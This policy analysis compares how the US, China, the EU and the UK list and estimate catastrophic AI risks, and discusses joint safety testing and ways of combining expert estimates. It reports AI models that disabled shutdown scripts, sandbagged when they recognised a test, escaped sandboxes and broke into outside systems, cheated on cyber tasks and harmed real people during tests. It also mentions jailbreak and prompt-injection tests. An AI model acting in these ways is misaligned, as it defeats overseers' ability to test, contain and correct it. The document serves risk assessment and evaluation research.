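Loss of control has been in the series from the start. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) traces how the wording has changed. The 2024 version said it was impossible to rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence as a possible trigger. The 2026 version is more concrete because TC260 now had incidents to cite. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, possibly beyond human prediction and control.

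TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks by people using AI from those that AI agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also warns that uneven AI development could upset the balance of cyber capabilities.

The 2025 version focuses more on weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Despite the words "loss of control", this is a misuse scenario, because the fear is that terrorists or extremists could get the knowledge from an AI system. A negotiator who matched the two governments' lists by searching for that phrase would misclassify this risk.

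That version covered nearly thirty risks, and a list that long shows little about priorities. Sheehan and Singer note that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they doubt this will change. The frameworks are guidance, but China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

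China also treats foreign AI as a danger. The day before the new framework came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. TC260 also lists the threat of other countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. The United States uses export controls to make itself safer, so the two countries' analyses would disagree about whether these controls reduce risk or add to it.

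Two other documents are easily mistaken for Chinese government policy. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, wrote a framework that calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. The framework is good evidence of what some Chinese researchers worry about, but it doesn't commit the government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a mostly Chinese group that wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference. The report states that it represents no country's position. It describes crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It says catastrophic risks could have graver consequences, but that the conditions that would trigger them are poorly understood. It doesn't cover military use.

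### The EU and the UK

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (the EU Code) has the most explicit list, which names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

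The EU Code does not rank these risks, and it requires companies to look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a company's own policy, draws mainly on this chapter of the Code, so some developers may adopt the list voluntarily. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so it does not treat a model's nationality as a risk category.

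The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its 2025 research agenda also covers autonomous systems and AI's influence on people, so its scope is closer to the EU's than the announcement suggested. The institute does not publish a ranking of these risks. It does not list military use as a research area, although it works with the defence ministry's scientists.

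Nearly every frontier model is developed outside the UK, so it is natural for the institute to judge models by their behaviour. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed one of the institute's test sandboxes in August 2026. This is evidence about containment, and it would be just as worrying if the model were American.

| | US (federal) | China | EU | UK |
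|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes (2025 framework) | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Research topic, not a listed risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Mainly as foreign influence | Mainly as control of content | Yes | Research topic |
| Apparent top priority | Cyberattacks | Political content in binding rules; agents in the newest framework | No ranking | No ranking |
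| Military use | Separate policy | No dedicated section | Excluded | Not a listed area |
| Foreign models as a threat | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Are the powers converging or drawing apart?

In July 2026 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reprinted a Forbes article, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which gives its author's own view. It argues that governments increasingly agree on four risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It also describes agreement on testing models before release, reporting incidents, and using computing power to decide which models need scrutiny.

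These four risks are almost exactly the four in the EU Code. The documents support two of them well, since every government lists biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The US Treasury Secretary also said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The documents give much less support for persuasion, because the EU is concerned with the manipulation of whole populations, the American plan with foreign influence, and China's binding rules with content the Communist Party objects to. A post criticising the party could count as harm in a Chinese estimate and as free speech in a European one.

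Some of the other evidence is also weaker than it seems. The article cites a framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as the UAE's contribution, and the one from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia as part of China's. Its American examples include state laws and a draft bill in Congress. It presents Executive Order 14409 as a template for testing before deployment, but Tanner and colleagues found that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying which models it covers. Agreement on a computing threshold would usefully settle which models to examine, but governments could still examine them for different dangers.

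The Brookings commentary argues that the states diverge, mostly using evidence about institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with no Western members. The United States has been building Pax Silica, a 24-signatory partnership on chips, AI and mineral supply chains. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion whose participants thought that distrust between the United States and China was limiting cooperation, and that the two countries might split over standards for AI agents.

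The same participants thought views of the risks themselves were converging. They noted that categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments support, now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before there was evidence of artificial general intelligence. Written submissions to the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva also suggest that governments can name a risk without giving it priority. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

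The two cases are largely compatible. China's new framework contains evidence for both, since TC260 calls for shared norms on catastrophic risk and also names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for cooperation. On balance, convergence on the list of dangers looks real but weaker than GCSP's article suggests. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 framework was aimed mainly at Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what its drafters believe about these dangers. They also saw no sign that it was meant to prepare for a particular international agreement.

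A list of dangers also leaves out who the attacker is, and the United States and China disagree most about attackers. Both can estimate the risk that a terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen. But China would want to include American agencies using American models against Chinese infrastructure, and the United States would want to include Chinese state hackers and backdoors in Chinese models. Neither is likely to accept a joint estimate of how often its own government attacks the other. A shared model of cyber risk would probably have to start with criminals and terrorists, so it would omit some of the most capable attackers.

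### What all four could estimate

The strongest overlap is the fear that groups outside government will misuse AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to mount large cyberattacks. However, the American list also includes explosives and the Chinese list includes missiles, while the UK focuses mainly on chemical and biological weapons.

Some form of loss of control is a plausible third item, though the US federal government would have to add it to its list of risks. It might be easiest to begin with behaviour that testers can observe, such as an AI agent evading shutdown or breaking out of a sandbox. The Chinese framework already describes such behaviour, and the EU and the UK cover it. A scenario in which AI seizes power from humanity would be harder to agree on, because it has no precedent and American and Chinese officials are both wary of arguments for slowing AI down.

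States would also need a rule for events that fit two categories. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessor could classify the break-in as a cyberattack or as a loss of control. A state that had only the cyberattack category, and defined it as human misuse, would omit the event from its estimate. A state that had both categories but no rule against double counting could count it twice.

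### How a missing threat changes the total

Suppose two governments accept the same figures for the annual chance that AI contributes to a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. State A counts three threats, but State B has no threat model for loss of control. The figures are invented, and the totals assume that the threats are independent.

| Threat | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.8% | 0.8% |
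| Cyber misuse | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Loss of control | 1.2% | Not counted |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 2.3% | 1.1% |

State A's total is 1 − (0.992 × 0.997 × 0.988), or about 2.3%. State B leaves out the last factor, loss of control, and gets about 1.1%. Under a ceiling of 2%, A would have to act and B would not, although they agree on every risk they both estimated. Better tests or more experts on biology and cyber would not close the gap. If the ceiling were on expected deaths, B's total would be too low by the number of deaths expected from loss of control.

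Omitting one kind of disaster can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a science assistant adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological disaster and 0.1 to that of a loss-of-control disaster, while an autonomous agent that runs company networks adds 0.1 and 0.9. State A, which counts both risks, would consider the agent more dangerous, at about 1.0 point against 0.6. State B, which counts only the biological risk, would consider the assistant more dangerous, at 0.5 against 0.1, and would put its strictest safeguards on the model that State A considers less dangerous.

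If all four governments leave out military use, their estimates of the total risk from frontier AI may match closely and still be too low. A close match would suggest that the estimates are consistent, but it could not reveal a threat that every government had left out.

States could set a common ceiling that covers only the threats they all agree on. Their totals would then be comparable, but the ceiling would allow more total risk than its stated figure. In the example, a 2% ceiling on biological and cyber misuse would leave out the 1.2% risk from loss of control.

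A blank is also ambiguous. State B may have studied loss of control and judged it negligible, assigned it to another agency, kept its estimate secret, or never looked. If State B's report listed every threat that any participant had named, with either an estimate or the reason none was given, State A could at least add its own 1.2% for loss of control and see that this threat alone explained the disagreement.

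## Do government testers get the same result from the same model?

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics test. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

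The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the exercise as a pilot for joint testing. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. After they fixed both settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

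An error of that size can change whether a model passes. If Murray and colleagues' nine-in-ten cut-off had applied to the whole mathematics test, Llama would have failed in Singapore before the correction and passed after it.

The institutes also used a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Llama scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American team had spent extra time on its prompt and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Each score was right for its own protocol, so to reach a single number the teams would have had to agree first on how much effort to put into the prompt.

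The pilot is good evidence about method because three expert teams that met every week did not get the same number at the first attempt. This holds even though Llama 3.1 is long out of date and the institutes knew that both tests were probably too easy to tell leading models apart.

### Ten languages and the problem of grading

The Network's second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, removed most of these differences by design. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated about 700 prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

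*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the share of acceptable answers in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

The remaining difficulty was grading. Another language model judged each answer, and people who knew the language then checked its verdicts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until the human reviewers found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Some reviewers also changed their own verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. Some answers were hard to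 classify because the tested model opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Some disagreement between national graders may reflect real differences in risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that what counts as meaningful help to an attacker depends on local regulations, infrastructure and attacker behaviour. The same answer could therefore be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, and a common grading rule would hide such a difference.

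A smaller part of the exercise tested hacking skills. The members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, a testing tool built by the UK institute, to read the logs. They reported that this saved much of the time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results.

### Agents that sometimes noticed the test

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a malicious instruction.

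The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives far lower pass rates than the earlier exercise. The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57%, depending on the language), and the smaller one passed 23% (14% to 35%). English had the highest overall pass rate, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model.

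An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A less capable agent could therefore look unsafe, and a more capable version might pass more of the harmless tasks while becoming better at the malicious ones.

Two language models acted as judges, and they often disagreed with the human graders. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the average disagreement at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, which is at least as large as the smaller agent's pass rate. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin. If states relied on automated grading, scores might be too high in one country's language and too low in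 another's.

The UK led the other half of the exercise, on cyberattacks. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from a common set-up and varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt produced almost no extra successes. However, one of the two models did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so some scores may have been too low.

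These results are mildly encouraging for comparable testing. But one model ended its attempts early and the other used its extra tokens poorly. UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hide the abilities of stronger models.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers.

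The guide says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, because otherwise they are comparing graders rather than models, but they don't always have to use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may handicap another, so a rigidly uniform protocol can give a misleading comparison of what the models can do. Capability elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities to the level a test is meant to measure. That level may be typical performance in ordinary use, but estimating catastrophic risk usually requires the best performance the model can reach. In either case, elicitation may differ from model to model.

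With this flexibility, an evaluator can inflate the score by repeatedly adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce it. The guide therefore recommends dividing a test into three sets of questions. Evaluators explore with a handful, tune their prompts and settings on a larger set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported result. They should also record every setting they tried, run several trials per question, keep full logs and check a sample of the automated grades against human ones.

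If the institutes had followed these rules in 2024, they would probably have found the cause of the mathematics gap sooner. The gap on the reading test might have remained, but readers could have seen why.

The list of exclusions is long, and an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on most of the items.

| Outside the guide's scope | What a risk estimate needs it for |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack or evade its operators |
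| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards) | How far safeguards reduce misuse |
| Human uplift studies | How much a model helps a person who wants to build a weapon |
| Tests of a model's tendencies | How often a model would do something dangerous that it is able to do |
| Expert assessment of specialised skills | Whether a model can do a professional's work, for example in a laboratory |
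| Interpretation of results | How a score becomes a probability of harm |

The guide says that many of its practices also suit agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest. But Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind the SaferAI team's cyber estimates, tests agents. So even in the domain with the best data, the main evidence comes from a kind of test that the Network has not yet standardized.

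The members have not agreed on how tests relate to harm either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists whether evaluations should use risk models at all as an open question. As some participants observed, many evaluations don't measure risk. A business choosing a chatbot may not need a risk model, but governments that wanted to enforce a risk ceiling would. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, which would fill one of the gaps in the table.

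### Why tests of dangerous abilities should vary more

None of the three exercises had several institutes independently test the same dangerous ability, each with its own protocol, so they don't show how much such results would differ. There are good reasons to expect larger gaps than on a mathematics test, where a strong model scores close to full marks whatever the tester does.

UK AISI's compute budget for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, is up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the limit in the 2025 exercise. An institute with a lower limit would record fewer completed steps for any model that was still making progress when it reached that limit.

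**Number of attempts.** A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. One institute could report 20% and another 67%, and both would be right. The lower figure describes an attacker who has one chance, and the higher one describes an attacker who can keep trying. Small samples also add noise. The 60% success rate that Anterola and colleagues used for Mythos Preview came from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

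Scores can vary with the prompts and tools a tester uses. The US testing body, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also says that its scores on a well-known software engineering test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

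Test results can depend on the tester's access to the model. CAISI tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. A government that could use only the public versions would be measuring refusals along with ability. Versions of a model with the same name can also perform differently. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

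**Test conditions.** UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute has since tightened its controls because agents took action against real people during a test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute checked cheated on cyber tasks. A tester who missed the cheating would record a higher score than one who caught it.

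**Models that detect the test.** The Network's guide warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and may not mention that it has noticed. In the 2025 exercise, one agent agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused in real life, in which case the test overstated the danger. Conversely, a model that hides its abilities when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Two institutes whose test environments differ in realism could therefore make opposite errors about the same model.

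Most of these problems make a failure harder to interpret than a success. If a model completes an attack without cheating, it has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the budget may also have been too small, the prompt may have been poor, or the government may have preferred not to test thoroughly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an institute that ran the test only three times would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success.

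UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both models in the title broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Another state could accept the first finding with some confidence, but it might want to know how hard the testers had tried before it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to do it.

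### Two verdicts on DeepSeek V4 Pro

In 2026 the American and British institutes separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and published different findings. In May, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at five months on a set of short cyber tasks.

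| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | Cyber only |
| Comparable earlier model | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (short tasks) |
| Estimated lag | About 8 months | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on a long attack |
| Budget for cyber tasks | 1 million "weighted" tokens | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, five attempts |

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It had committed to its set in advance and included some non-public tests, which a developer can't train a model to pass.

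The two governments' findings conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. CAISI averaged over five fields, while UK AISI looked at only one. The UK's results also differ from each other by more than two months, because on "The Last Ones" DeepSeek's model did worse than a model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The token budgets are hard to compare, since CAISI weights its tokens and UK AISI apparently does not.

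CAISI's and UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the view that most of their disagreement about DeepSeek probably comes from asking different questions. On the roughly similar question of GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, the institutes used different tests but both found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, with UK AISI basing its conclusion on its short tasks. CAISI rated the model's overall ability lower, level with GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6.

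Those questions follow from the institutes' jobs. NIST, CAISI's parent body, says CAISI must assess the state of international AI competition, and an average across fields makes sense for that purpose. UK AISI wanted to know how long defenders have before dangerous cyber abilities appear in open-weight models. A government that planned its defences around the American figure could expect three more months to prepare than the British results on short tasks suggest.

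The two institutes then worked together on Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a single finding, that the model is well below the latest frontier models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month gave it 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The 3-point difference is too small to affect the ranking, but a change of that size could move a score across a nearby legal threshold.

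Governments that publish a joint report avoid the embarrassment of publishing different numbers, but they lose a way to catch errors. The institutes found the faulty settings in 2024 only because three teams had run the same test separately and could see that their results didn't match.

### China's part in joint testing

China is not a member of the Network, and no Chinese institute is listed as a participant in any of the three exercises. Mandarin was one of the languages in the second and third exercises. In the second, Australia repeated Singapore's Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Nobody has therefore checked whether graders from a Chinese institute would agree with the Network's graders about which answers are harmful.

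CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers without help from China because the developers had published the weights. A Chinese institute could not do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are private, and it would need the developers' cooperation to switch off their safeguards. It could more easily start by repeating the Mandarin part of the multilingual exercise. Both models in that exercise are open-weight, and Singapore has put the test set in its public testing toolkit, Moonshot (unrelated to the company of that name). The institute could run the prompts, grade the answers and compare its verdicts with the published ones without joining the Network.

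## Can expert judgement be combined across countries?

Even if a Chinese and an American institute got identical test scores, experts would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the problem is more basic than missing data, because analysts have not yet imagined some of the possible harms and tend to infer future dangers from past ones.

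People make estimates about events that have never happened. The US government asks insurers, for example, what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner and the wind. But the insurers only have to estimate the damage, while experts applying a risk ceiling would also have to estimate how likely the attack is.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

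The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects experts' judgements without having them meet. An organiser sends them a questionnaire, collects their estimates and reasons, and returns a summary without names. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle often repeats two or three times. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor or a senior official to sway the others by rank. But experts may still drift toward the majority without learning anything new. If ninety panellists came from one country and ten from another, the ten would receive summaries that mostly reflected the larger group's views.

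The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Murray and colleagues used for their cyber estimates, lets the experts talk to each other. After the first private estimates, a facilitator shows the group everyone's figures without names and leads a discussion, mainly to find out whether people read the question differently or know different facts. The experts then revise their estimates in private, without having to agree, and the facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. The discussion is probably the most useful part for an international panel, but an expert might hesitate to contradict their own government during it.

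Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts by asking them "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will, alongside the questions of real interest. For each quantity, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported last quarter, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten true answers will fall between the low and high values.

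The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The first expert's ranges miss the truth once on each side, and the second's miss it three times on each side. If the remaining true values fall evenly above and below each expert's middle estimates, the scores are about 0.83 and 0.002. The model weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and it gives no weight to anyone whose score is below a cut-off. Here the first expert would get nearly all the weight.

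International panels have used such methods before. In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission jointly asked American and European experts about the consequences of reactor accidents. Some seed questions were easy to find because researchers can release a harmless tracer into the air and measure how it spreads, but nobody can run a comparable trial of an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen.

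### How to combine 10% and 0.1%

If one country's panel puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled disaster at 10% and another's puts it at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the panels' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two panels' odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111 and 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.001. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.0105, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.04%. If the ceiling were 2%, the same two panel estimates would give a combined risk above it under the first rule and below it under the second.

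The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two panels is right and each is equally likely to be the one. Even if the second panel lowered its estimate to zero, the mean would still be 5%, so the first panel's higher estimate would still count. Murray and colleagues' simulation works in much the same way, because each draw takes all its values from a single expert.

The geometric mean of the odds treats both estimates as summaries of evidence and takes the midpoint between their odds in terms of ratios, which makes it very sensitive to low estimates. If the second panel said one in a million, the combined figure would be 0.03%. If either panel said zero, the combined figure would be zero whatever the other panel thought.

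The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both panels accept a finding that multiplies the odds by ten. The geometric rule gives 9.5% whether the update comes before or after the estimates are combined. The arithmetic rule gives 27% if the update comes before and 35% if it comes after, so an agreement that used this rule would have to specify the order.

Neither rule accounts for whether the panels interpret the same evidence differently or have different evidence. If one panel knows more, the best estimate may be close to its figure rather than halfway between the two. The median is a good alternative for combining many experts' estimates because a few extreme answers barely affect it, but with only two national figures it equals the arithmetic mean.

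States would also have to decide whether to give equal weight to each country or to each expert. If eighty experts from one country said 10% and twenty from another said 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would be 8.02% with experts weighted equally and 5.05% with countries weighted equally.

### What panels have said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run from September to November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, and participants estimated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 potential raters. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million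 deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as global democratic collapse.

Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average estimate for catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Eighteen of the 24 risks had average estimates of 10% or more. With "pragmatic" safeguards, which the questionnaire deliberately left vague, the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12%.

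These numbers are high partly because of the wording. Losses of $100 billion over five years are enough to count, and the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025 alone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One expert might therefore be thinking of fraud and another of a pandemic when both answer 20%. The interval also understates the disagreement because it measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual views. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic level was.

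Other panels have given far lower estimates for far larger disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and other forecasters how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Panel | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, no new safeguards | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21% (mean) |
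| Forecasting panel, slow AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (median expert) |
| Forecasting panel, rapid AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 1% (median expert) |
| Forecasting panel | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |

The panels may disagree much less than the table suggests, because they used different thresholds for deaths. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a minority of very worried experts can pull up.

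The answer format can also greatly change people's estimates. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Even with a perfectly translated question, two countries that used different answer formats could get results they couldn't combine.

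Organisers can also ask experts the narrower question of what a given test result would imply, as Murray and colleagues did for their cyber estimates. They also cite work on biological risk in which researchers started from a hypothetical finding that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The researchers then estimated how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic. Such questions suit an international exercise because the panels don't first have to agree on what today's models can do.

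### Do Chinese and Western experts disagree?

The Delphi study can't show whether expert judgement can be combined across countries. MIT's own summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions participants from Tsinghua University in Beijing. But among those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe and only 17 people were from Asia. The paper does not break its estimates down by region, and 17 people spread over 24 risks would be too few for a useful comparison.

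The best numbers come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey.

| Question | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar (2024) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the overall outcome of human-level AI is "extremely bad" (2024) | 5% | 5% |
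| Years until human-level AI (2017) | 28 (China only) | 76 (US only) |

The figures are medians. Researchers educated in Europe also gave 5% on extinction. Researchers educated in Asia were, if anything, more worried about extinction, but the gap disappeared on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Both surveys assigned people to regions by where they had studied as undergraduates, and "Asia" includes far more than China. Many of the Asian respondents in 2017 were studying or working outside Asia.

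Some newer evidence points the other way. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people with experience of Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there that AI would rapidly improve itself. One said Chinese companies were focused on applications and making money. However, interviewees also described German and British researchers as sceptical, and the paper describes its international data as limited. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) found that 80% of 1,028 students at two top Beijing universities expected AI to do more good than harm. But students are not experts, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm while still seeing a 10% chance of disaster.

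None of these surveys collected estimates of the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe from a sizeable group of experts working in China. The evidence is therefore weak, but it gives little reason to assume that a Chinese panel's estimate would be a hundredth of an American panel's. In the 2024 survey, regions differed by at most a factor of two.

### Choosing the experts

The choice of experts may matter more than their nationality. Saeri and colleagues required two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk and governance, and they let people nominate themselves. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people who were more worried. Respondents to a broader survey seemed less worried. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits.

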